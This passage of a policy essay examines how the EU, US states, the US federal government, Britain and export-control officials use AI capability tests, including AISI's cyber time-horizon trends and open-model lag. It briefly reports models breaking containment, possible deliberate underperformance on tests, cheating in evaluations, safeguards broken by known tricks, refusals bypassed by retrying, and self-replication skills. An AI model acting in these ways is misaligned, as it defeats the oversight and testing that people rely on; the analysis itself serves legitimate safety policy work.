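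The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these developers on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists them: it can request documents, obtain access to a model for its own tests, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, added that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models, as Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, a German report, quoted him. The EU's recent delay to some other parts of the Act did not affect these powers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

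The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides the requests into two sets. One covered safety, security, tests by outside evaluators, and how companies monitor models already on the market. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Companies may decline to answer simple requests about certain AI systems, but Mondaq interprets the rules for general-purpose models as stricter, with fines for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer.

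If a developer's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test the model itself, then require changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model in the EU. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German trade report, the Commission doesn't want to rely on developers' own accounts and is building secure environments for these tests.

On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, with input from a panel of independent experts. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Commission asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese news report, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying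 that companies had filed incident reports but that her officials had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

Break-ins prompted these questions, so the harm had already happened and nobody had to infer it from a test score. But an authority that waits for incidents can't prevent the first one. The value of capability assessments to the Commission depends on whether it will require safeguards because of an assessment's findings alone, which it has not yet done publicly. Virkkunen described formal investigations as a possible next step.

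The AI Office may also lack the capacity to use what it receives. It has about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express, and Benifei considers that far too few. Lawfare cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The power to demand access to models is also less useful when another government can interrupt that access. After American export-control orders, the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model, and an unnamed EU official admitted that this could happen again.

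The AI Office is also deciding who qualifies as an independent outside evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July workshop where officials proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. They want evaluators to be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Under a strict reading, it would be hard to accept Accenture as an evaluator of Anthropic, because the two companies have a joint business group. The Office says its views may change, and it has since asked experts for advice on evaluators who work inside a company.

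### American laws and the federal order

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek penalties if they don't. This makes a voluntary policy such as Anthropic's enforceable, but the law gives the state no power to approve or stop a release. Developers also write their own frameworks, and can change them if they publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic already did this voluntarily when it weakened its commitment to pause, a change that SB 53 would have required it to disclose but would not have prevented.

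Other bills in the state concern the people who check developers' claims. The first draft of SB 813, from 2025, provided for private bodies to certify AI developers, and gave certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. The first draft of AB 1405 provided for a public register of AI auditors. Certification would give assessment findings an immediate use, because a good result would change the developer's legal position. It would also give developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier.

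The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban and resembles California's law. To enforce the ban, regulators would have needed to show how likely a model was to cause harm. Under the final version, they mostly need to show that a company failed to publish required information, report an incident, or follow its own framework, which is far easier to prove and depends much less on capability tests.

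These state laws might not last in their present form. In June, the law firm Pillsbury reported a bipartisan draft in Congress that would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws.

The federal government has relied on cooperation instead. The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) told several agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities within 60 days. The director of the NSA decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily ask whether a model under development qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to selected "trusted partners". The government helps choose those partners, which could include operators of critical infrastructure. The order expressly rules out a compulsory licence for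 releasing a model. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, and that the White House postponed a planned signing over concerns about American competitiveness.

The order gives the government no way to stop a release, but its tests can still be useful because they can change what the government itself does. The order tells agencies to strengthen the defences of federal computers and sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. If the government learns a month early that a model can break into a common kind of software, it can help fix that software before the release. This depends on developers taking part and on agencies being able to make repairs within the month. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that the order is voluntary in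 form but creates substantial machinery for testing models before release, which a later law could make compulsory.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money, assess the test, while the agencies keep the final decision. This is a sensible compromise, because publishing a cyber test would show attackers what to try, and developers might train their models on it.

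### Britain's advisory institute

AISI can't require a developer to submit a model or delay a release. It tests models by agreement and passes what it finds to the developer and to ministers. It can therefore report tentative findings, such as a suspicion that a safeguard is weak, without having to defend them in court. A developer might also share more with a body that can't punish it. But developers are least certain to cooperate when a test could embarrass them, which is when the public most needs the test. Ministers who receive a worrying result can warn, persuade or propose legislation, and if they propose legislation, legislators can use the finding too.

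### Who has to prove what

When the evidence about a model is ambiguous, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, contrasts two positions. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have proposed international limits on AI development, want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety".

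Righetti worries that policymakers often can't tell what a score means. He thinks a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes may still not be dangerous. Anthropic met the same ambiguity in its biology tests. Righetti therefore recommends starting from the result that would clearly persuade policymakers and the public to pause development, and working backwards to a practical test. His example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a bioweapon.

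Miotti and Wasil's rule would make developers wait for such a trial, much as a drug company can't sell a medicine until it has shown that the medicine is safe and effective. Making developers produce the evidence is reasonable because they know the model better and have more money for tests.

The choice between these rules affects which tests are useful, because proving danger takes a test with few false alarms, while proving safety takes one that rarely misses a danger. In the earlier example, the regulator allowed release by default, and only test B was useful to it. Suppose instead that the regulator believes 20% of models are dangerous. It would then forbid release unless a test gave it reason to allow it. A clean result from test A lowers the chance of danger to 2.7%, low enough to allow release, and the test is worth 5.4 per model. A clean result from test B lowers it only to 11.2%,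 still above the regulator's limit of 10%, so test B is now worth nothing.

The second kind of test is very hard to build for AI. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that a model's failure on a test shows it is safe only if evaluators have thought of every way the model could cause harm, any model that can do the dangerous task can also do the proxy task, and the evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities. Predicting that the next model will be safe requires more assumptions, such as that some warning ability will appear long enough before the dangerous one for someone to notice.

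Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify some of these assumptions when the danger is a person misusing a model, because evaluators can try to match that person's knowledge and tools. They see no clear way to do so for a model acting on its own, which might deliberately underperform on tests or find a route to harm that no human considered. They want regulation to require developers to list and justify their assumptions, with review by outside experts. They also think development should stop if a test shows unacceptable danger or if the justifications are inadequate.

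The demand for a halt would currently stop much frontier development, because its own supporters believe nobody can justify some of the assumptions. People who think the danger is extreme may welcome that, but others will see it as a ban presented as a testing rule. The demand to publish the list of assumptions is easier to accept, because a regulator that receives them with a score can check the weakest one and question the developer about any important omission.

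Righetti's approach has the opposite problem. A persuasive trial is likely to finish too late, as Anthropic's laboratory study did. Requiring proof of danger therefore favours release even when there is little evidence that a model is safe. A regulator could use a cheap test to decide who bears the burden of proof. The government would have to show that a model is dangerous unless the test raised an alarm, in which case the developer would have to add safeguards or show that the alarm was false. Anthropic applied a similar rule to itself with Opus 4.

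None of the laws described here fully adopts either position. The EU requires developers to assess risks and document what they did, but the Commission has to establish a breach before it can fine them. Virkkunen has gone further in her remarks. The Swiss news report *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* (cash.ch) quotes her as saying that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, though she added that such talk may be partly marketing. A strict rule of that kind would give companies a reason to stop admitting that their systems are dangerous.

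### What a finding must contain to be usable

In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk on practice at the American research institute RAND, Wei (2025) advises evaluators to start by choosing a capability that policymakers care about and can act on, whether through existing measures such as export controls and the Biological Weapons Convention or through a promising new one. This may not be the most worrying capability. Evaluators then choose a method, and more realistic methods require more money, time and expertise. Wei says the report should be short enough for someone with a minute to spare, and should explain what the result means for real-world risk and what the reader could do about it.

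This is good advice for reaching legislators, who have many other problems to deal with. But evaluators who test only what already worries politicians will rarely tell them about anything new, and may come to prefer results that attract attention. A regulator also needs the same tests applied to every company, including the tests that produce dull results.

Wei warns that small increases in danger can each look harmless but add up to a large one, so reports should compare scores with a fixed threshold of risk. This requires someone to connect the score to harm. A legislator may accept a plausible account of how a capability leads to an attack, with a rough estimate of how many people could carry it out. A regulator that wants to restrict one product needs to connect that model's score, with its actual safeguards in place, to a risk that the law recognises.

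Regulators also need results that someone else can reproduce. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in the wording of a prompt can significantly change how a model performs. A company could therefore dispute an unfavourable result by running the test slightly differently. Testers can prepare by recording the exact model version, the prompts, the tools available to the model, the number of attempts, and the grading rules. If the test is secret, an independent body with clearance could repeat it.

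Finally, the report needs to state how often the test is wrong. Repeated runs show how much a score varies by chance, and results from widely used models that have caused no serious harm give a rough idea of how often the test raises false alarms. The rate of missed dangers is much harder to estimate, because testers would need models they already know to be dangerous. They can train a model to hide an ability and check whether their methods find it, but such a model may behave differently from one that learned to hide an ability by itself. For now, a regulator can use a clean result as a reason to look elsewhere first, but would struggle to defend it as proof of safety.

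## The view that governments gain most from tracking trends

A finding about one model is usually out of date by the time a law based on it takes effect or a slow project, such as repairing hospital computer systems, is finished. A minister planning either has more use for an estimate of what models will be able to do by then than for an assessment of any current model.

Governments can also use such an estimate without any power over developers. British ministers can't block a release on AISI's advice, but they can strengthen public services, pay for more testing and start negotiating with other countries. All of these are slow, so a finding is valuable if it leads ministers to start sooner. The UK government's announcement of AISI's first report on trends, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described the aim as understanding AI systems "as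 they evolve, not after the fact".

### How testers build a trend

AISI's post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains how the method works for cyberattacks. AISI starts with a fixed set of tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. Each task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

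Every model attempts the tasks with the same budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. (Tokens are the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes.) From the success rates, AISI estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, which is its time horizon at 80% reliability. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. AISI then takes the most capable model at each date and fits an exponential curve to their time horizons. The steepness of the curve gives the doubling time, d:

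horizon after t months = horizon now × 2^(t/d)

Errors that make a test misleading about a single model can still leave the trend across models accurate. Suppose a test understates every model's time horizon by half. A developer relying on it might release a dangerous model by mistake, but the estimated doubling time would still be correct, because halving every point on the curve doesn't change how long it takes to double. The trend would be wrong if the percentage error grew or shrank from one model to the next.

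The two purposes therefore require different methods. To judge one model, testers should use the hardest suitable tasks and try everything they can to draw out its abilities. To measure a trend, they should run the same tasks in the same way each time, even if better methods have become available. AISI chose to favour the trend by setting a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the institute acknowledges that this limit understates what the newest models can do.

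### AISI's first Trends Report

AISI had tested over 30 advanced models since November 2023 before it published a general account of their progress. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers language models that came out between 2022 and October 2025. Its domains are cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the ability to work autonomously, loss of human control, safeguards, and effects on society. The main figures are:

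| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at the level of an apprentice | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50% success, 2025 |
| Length of cyber task that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 |
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40% success, mid-2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below the score of PhD-level experts, 2022 | Up to 60% above it, 2025 |
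| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60% success, summer 2025 |
| Expert time needed to break safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a system that came out six months later |

In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete an expert-level cyber task, which typically requires more than ten years of experience.

The biology result is less dramatic than it looks, because the experts scored only 38% on these questions, and a score 60% higher is about 61%. AISI has better evidence of practical help from a study in which non-experts wrote instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those who used advanced models had 4.7 times higher odds of writing feasible instructions than those with only the internet. However, models still struggled with the full process of designing a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that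 genetic engineers use.

The self-replication figure comes from 11 of the 20 tasks in RepliBench, AISI's test of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. Models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install a copy of themselves and keep it running. Real replication would require a model to complete every step in sequence without being noticed, so a 60% success rate on separate tasks doesn't mean a model has a 60% chance of replicating itself.

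The safeguard figure compares only two systems, which is too few to show a trend. AISI broke through the protections of every system it tested, and simple, widely known tricks worked on some recent systems. Across a wider set of models, it found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. A government could reasonably plan on models becoming more capable, but it has no similar reason to expect them all to become better protected.

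AISI's report doesn't name the models or the companies behind them. AISI wants to show the general direction of progress, and it warns against using the report to compare developers or as a forecast. Anonymous results suit a minister planning for the next few years, who rarely needs to know which company built which model. But they are harder for outsiders to check, and a regulator could do very little with them.

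AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that the institute published the report because it had come to believe that the public also needed its results, which it had until then shared mainly within government and with AI companies. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the government will use the report to inform policy decisions and its work with developers, but doesn't name any particular decision.

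### What a faster doubling time changes

In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it lowered the estimate to 4.7 months. Some of this change may come from using a different period. The figures in the December report go back to early 2023, while the February estimate starts in late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step. AISI had also described eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time.

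Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April 2026, were then well above both trend lines. AISI wrote in May that it couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. It has since become more confident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes a December post in which AISI found "currently no evidence" that the acceleration since April would slow.

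The gap between the two estimates widens with the length of the process they inform:

| Time until a policy takes effect | Task length if it doubles every 8 months | Task length if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times as long | 2.4 times as long |
| 18 months | 4.8 times as long | 14 times as long |
| 36 months | 23 times as long | 202 times as long |

By the end of an 18-month legislative process, models would be able to complete tasks about 5 or about 14 times as long as they could at the start. The projections in the last row extend too far ahead to take literally, but they show why a statute that sets a fixed level of ability is likely to become outdated.

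The revision from eight months to 4.7 may not be worth much for that choice, however. A legislator who expects a fivefold change already has good reason to let a regulator update the threshold, and a fourteenfold change only strengthens that reason, so the best option in the value-of-information formula stays the same. The revision matters more for deciding when to start something, but a government making that decision also needs to know how soon a new ability will spread beyond the companies that first develop it.

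### How quickly open models catch up

A developer can monitor the users of a closed model, block their accounts and fix its safeguards. None of this works for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because people can remove the safeguards and run copies in private. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) treats the delay before an open model matches a closed one as time for defenders to prepare.

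AISI ran two open models on 70 of its cyber tasks and compared their scores with those of earlier closed models. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months overall, compared with six to ten months for open models from the first nine months of 2025.

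The open models were also cheaper to run. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got around this by retrying.

Suppose the best closed models can now complete one-hour attack tasks, and a government wants its hospitals ready before anyone can download a model that completes eight-hour ones. Going from one hour to eight takes three doublings, or 24 months at the slower rate and 14 at the faster. Downloadable models lag by four to seven months, so the government has 28 to 31 months at the slower rate and 18 to 21 at the faster. If preparing the hospitals takes 18 months, the revised estimate changes the decision, because ministers could wait most of a year at the slower rate but would have to start almost at once at the faster one.

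If open models follow four to seven months behind closed ones, an 18-month programme has to begin 11 to 14 months before the dangerous closed model comes out in order to finish by the time open models catch up. A test of that model would therefore come too late. This is probably the best argument for tracking trends, and it applies to any precaution that takes longer than the lag.

The lag could be longer than AISI's figure. AISI measured it by looking back from each new open model to the closed model it had matched, so a sudden jump by closed models doesn't show up until an open model catches up. In July, neither of the open models AISI tested had matched Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. Later that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed significantly below the most recent closed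 models. It was still better than GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Planning for a lag of four to seven months may therefore be too cautious, but preparing too early does a government much less harm than preparing too late.

### Other sources of evidence on trends

METR, the nonprofit whose staff now work inside Anthropic, measures time horizons on software tasks, a broader field than cyberattacks. AISI calculated from METR's results that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months with Mythos Preview included. These figures are close to AISI's own estimate of 4.7 months, which makes it less likely that either organization's result is an accident of the tasks it used. But AISI borrowed its method from METR, so both results could share a flaw in that method.

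The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI for governments. Its second edition came out on 3 February 2026. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), over 100 experts contributed under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes that the report sets out scenarios and forecasts for decision-makers but makes no specific policy recommendations.

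This helps governments that have no testing body of their own, and those that would hesitate to rely on British figures. It is also easier to agree on evidence without having to agree on policy at the same time. But if time horizons double every 4.7 months, they grow almost sixfold in a year, so an annual review may describe models far behind the newest ones. Such a review is more useful for understanding how risks arise than for estimating how much time ministers have left.

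### How far to trust the numbers

AISI's cyber tasks are no longer hard enough to measure the newest models' time horizons. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80%, testers need tasks that it sometimes fails. AISI therefore knows only that these time horizons are long. It is building harder tests, but this is slow. Its hardest simulated network took five months to design, build and secure, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it the first time AISI used it.

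Without a token limit, success rates would be so high that AISI couldn't calculate time horizons, but the limit doesn't affect every model equally. Older models used to get stuck early, so a larger budget rarely helped them. In work with the company Irregular, AISI found that recent models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from summer 2026, showed that raising the limit also changes how fast frontier models appear to improve. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that the gain is largest for newer models, so progress looks much faster with a large budget than with a small one.

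This kind of error does damage a trend, because it grows from one model to the next. The true pace is therefore probably faster than AISI's main estimate for anyone who can afford more tokens, as a serious attacker could. The $85 simulated attack used up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit used for the 4.7-month figure. AISI concludes that testers should report a model's ability as a curve that rises with spending, which is more accurate than a single doubling time but harder to explain to a minister.

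Other weaknesses could make the estimate too high or too low. AISI has few human timings for its six longest tasks, and different experts might have been faster or slower. The curve is based on a small number of models, although the estimate for the period before Mythos Preview stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them is left out. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some successes may reflect shortcuts rather than skill.

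The least certain step is from the trend to actual harm. AISI's targets have no defenders who notice an attack and respond, so a model with twice the time horizon won't necessarily do twice the damage, or any damage, to a well-protected company. AISI accepts that its results don't show when models will reach a particular threshold or how they would perform against defended systems. Ministers can rely on the trend's direction and its general scale, which is a matter of months, but a good plan would also work if the figure were 3 instead of 4.7.

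### Decisions that cite the trends

The clearest case so far comes from Britain. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He cited *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

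Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also promises that AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. These processes are slow, and a government would want to start them early, so they fit the case for tracking trends well.

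It's harder to say which trend persuaded him. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* connects his warning with the fall in AISI's doubling time from eight months to under five. In the business magazine Inc. Russia's account of the letter, the evidence is mostly about AI companies using AI for their own research. Claude models did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher now directs agents that do the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

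These are also trends, but they lack what makes AISI's cyber figures useful. They aren't based on a fixed set of tasks, and the numbers come from the companies' internal estimates, as the directors acknowledged. The directors were still right to warn the prime minister, since nobody outside the companies has better data. But his government is now acting partly on measurements that AISI can't repeat.

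Recent attacks also played a part. The week before Burnham spoke, a cyberattack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and he believed AI had assisted it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. An attack like the one on the department would probably have led to a review of government defences even without any trend. The extra £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence came from the Budget, and the announcement doesn't link that sum or any other measure to a doubling time.

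AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) presents the institute's new work on standards as a response to rapid progress in recent months. AISI doesn't want to make the standards compulsory. The trends have therefore influenced what the British government works on and how urgently, but they haven't yet produced a binding rule.

### What this reader needs

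A trend is only useful if somebody keeps measuring it. AISI promised regular editions of its Trends Report, but as of 25 November 2026, almost a year after the first, its website listed no second edition. The institute had instead published updates in separate posts about cyber time horizons, open models and token limits. A specialist can put these together, but an official in a health ministry or in another country probably won't.

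Continuity also depends on access to models, which AISI has only by agreement. In September 2026, AISI disclosed that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, and the White House had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until it had reviewed them. The following month, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A gap of a few months, which matters little in most official statistics, could hide a whole doubling in this one. Companies also use their best models internally for months before release, so even a complete series of public models lags behind the best models in use.

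Testers have to replace tasks that have become too easy while keeping results comparable over time. They can do this by also running some older models on the new tasks, so that the two sets of results overlap. AISI did something similar in its July study, using only the 70 of its 96 current tasks for which it had earlier results. It could also report every model's results at both a low and a high budget, which would show how much of the apparent progress comes from the budget limit.

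Finally, ministers need a summary that relates to the decisions they face. Few of them can act on "an 80% time horizon that doubles every 4.7 months". They would find it more useful to know that, if the pace before April 2026 continued, in 18 months models would be completing cyber tasks 12 to 21 times as long. They should also know that the newest models are ahead of that pace and that the tests involve no defenders. When the estimate changes, they need to hear quickly. AISI made its 4.7-month estimate in February but published it in May, when two models had already exceeded that trend.

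## The view that export-control officials should act on capability

A government that expects hostile states to use powerful AI models against it can strengthen its defences and use export controls to delay those states' access to the models. An AI capability assessment is valuable to export-control officials if it changes who they allow to have a technology. So far officials have relied mostly on computing power, because they can measure it before a model exists. Some critics think they should look at what the models can do.

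American rules matter most, since most advanced chips depend on American technology at some stage of production. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, lists the items that need an export licence and reviews each application. Depending on the item and the destination, it presumes approval, presumes denial, or judges each case separately.

### Chips, weights and access

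BIS has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It measures chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), roughly the number of calculations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each. These figures determine which chips need a licence, but officials decide who gets one. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips going to China and Macau with case-by-case review, although the chips' performance had not changed.

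A Chinese company that can't buy these chips may be able to rent time on them in another country. To stop companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments this way, BIS (2026) introduced a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading the work across sites (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

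In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS had extended its controls to model weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how a model behaves. The rule, described in Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), covered closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. Companies from the United States and 18 close allies could send weights to most countries if the recipients stored them securely, but nobody could send them to China or other embargoed countries. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one.

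In the legal text of its *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies trained on controlled chips. But the rule's guidelines for data centres still allowed them to offer access to models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers.

The rule never took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced its withdrawal in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS told its officers not to enforce the rule, but the control on weights stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule removed it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In the summer of 2026, US regulations therefore still included a compute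 threshold for weights, but it was not being enforced.

Access to a model is the hardest of these to fit into export law, because the weights stay on a server in the United States while the user may be anywhere. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, cites opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS concluded that using software on a remote server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it.

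### How far a compute threshold drifts

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of g each year, then:

compute needed after t years = compute needed today / g^t

A developer can match today's threshold model with a tenth of the compute after log 10 / log g years, which is about 2.1 years if g is 3 and about 1.3 years if g is 6. The table shows the training compute needed to match a model that takes 10^26 operations today.

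| Years from now | Compute falls threefold a year | Compute falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After three years, a rule fixed at 10^26 operations would miss a model as capable as the ones it originally covered if the developer had trained it with 27 or 216 times less compute.

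Whether officials should raise or lower the threshold depends on their aim. To keep hostile states from getting any model with a certain dangerous ability, they have to lower it every year, which brings in more and more developers. To protect America's lead, they should raise it as the best models use more compute. Gibson Dunn expected BIS to raise it. BIS's exemption for closed models weaker than the best open one also fits the aim of protecting America's lead, since withholding a model does little good when anyone can download a stronger one.

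A capability threshold doesn't have this problem, because a model that can break into well-protected systems is just as dangerous if its developer trained it cheaply. Officials would still need to revise the threshold when rivals gain the same ability or defences improve, but they would be responding to a change in the danger.

### Four tests for a threshold

The measure officials choose has to work as a legal rule and track harm. They need to know its value before the transfer and be able to check it without trusting the seller. It should also be hard for the seller to manipulate.

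| | Chip performance | Training compute | Measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known before transfer? | Yes, from the design | Yes, from the developer's training records | Yes for a finished model, after days or weeks of testing |
| Can an outsider verify it? | Yes, by testing a chip | Partly, from records of chips and cloud use | Yes with full access to the model, though results vary with method |
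| Can the seller game it? | By designing just below the limit | By training more efficiently, or by continuing training elsewhere | By hiding an ability or testing half-heartedly |
| Does it track harm? | Only indirectly | Loosely, and less well as methods improve | Best of the three, but harm also depends on who gets the model and what they already have |

A capability threshold can't replace a performance limit for chips, because the model that someone will train on a chip doesn't exist yet when the chip leaves the country. Model weights can be tested before transfer, because the developer has to finish training before it has anything to send. With access to a model, the transfer happens when the first foreign customer logs in, so officials have to finish testing before launch or restrict a product that people are already using.

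Verification is less of an advantage for compute than it may seem. Outsiders can't determine a model's training compute from its weights, so they have to rely on records from the developer or a cloud company. The January 2025 rule expected cloud companies to ask certain foreign customers training a model above the threshold whether they planned to export it. Gibson Dunn doubted that foreign developers would know the rule covered their models. A capability test also requires the developer's cooperation, but a testing body that has the model can repeat the test.

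Sellers can manipulate every measure to some extent. A developer could stay below a training threshold and then do a lot of extra training. BIS anticipated this for foreign data centres in its licensing programme. It would have allowed them to fine-tune a covered model only if this took no more than 25% of the original training compute. It had no similar rule for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one and needs far less compute.

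Under a capability test, a developer who wants a licence may look for dangerous abilities less carefully than it should. But it also wants customers to believe that its model is very capable, and officials can compare what it tells them with its advertising. For example, Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that Anthropic marketed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as its most powerful models and warned that Fable 5 could do serious damage without its safeguards.

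Capability tracks harm better than compute does. Christopher Kanan, an AI researcher at the University of Rochester, objected to the 2025 rule, arguing that more compute doesn't necessarily produce harmful abilities. Compute also doesn't account for safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so they took the same compute to train, but Fable 5 refuses many requests that Mythos 5 accepts. Officials controlling access to a product should therefore test it with its safeguards on and see how well they resist attack. When controlling exports of weights, officials should test the model without safeguards, because a recipient can remove them.

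### Compute as a first filter

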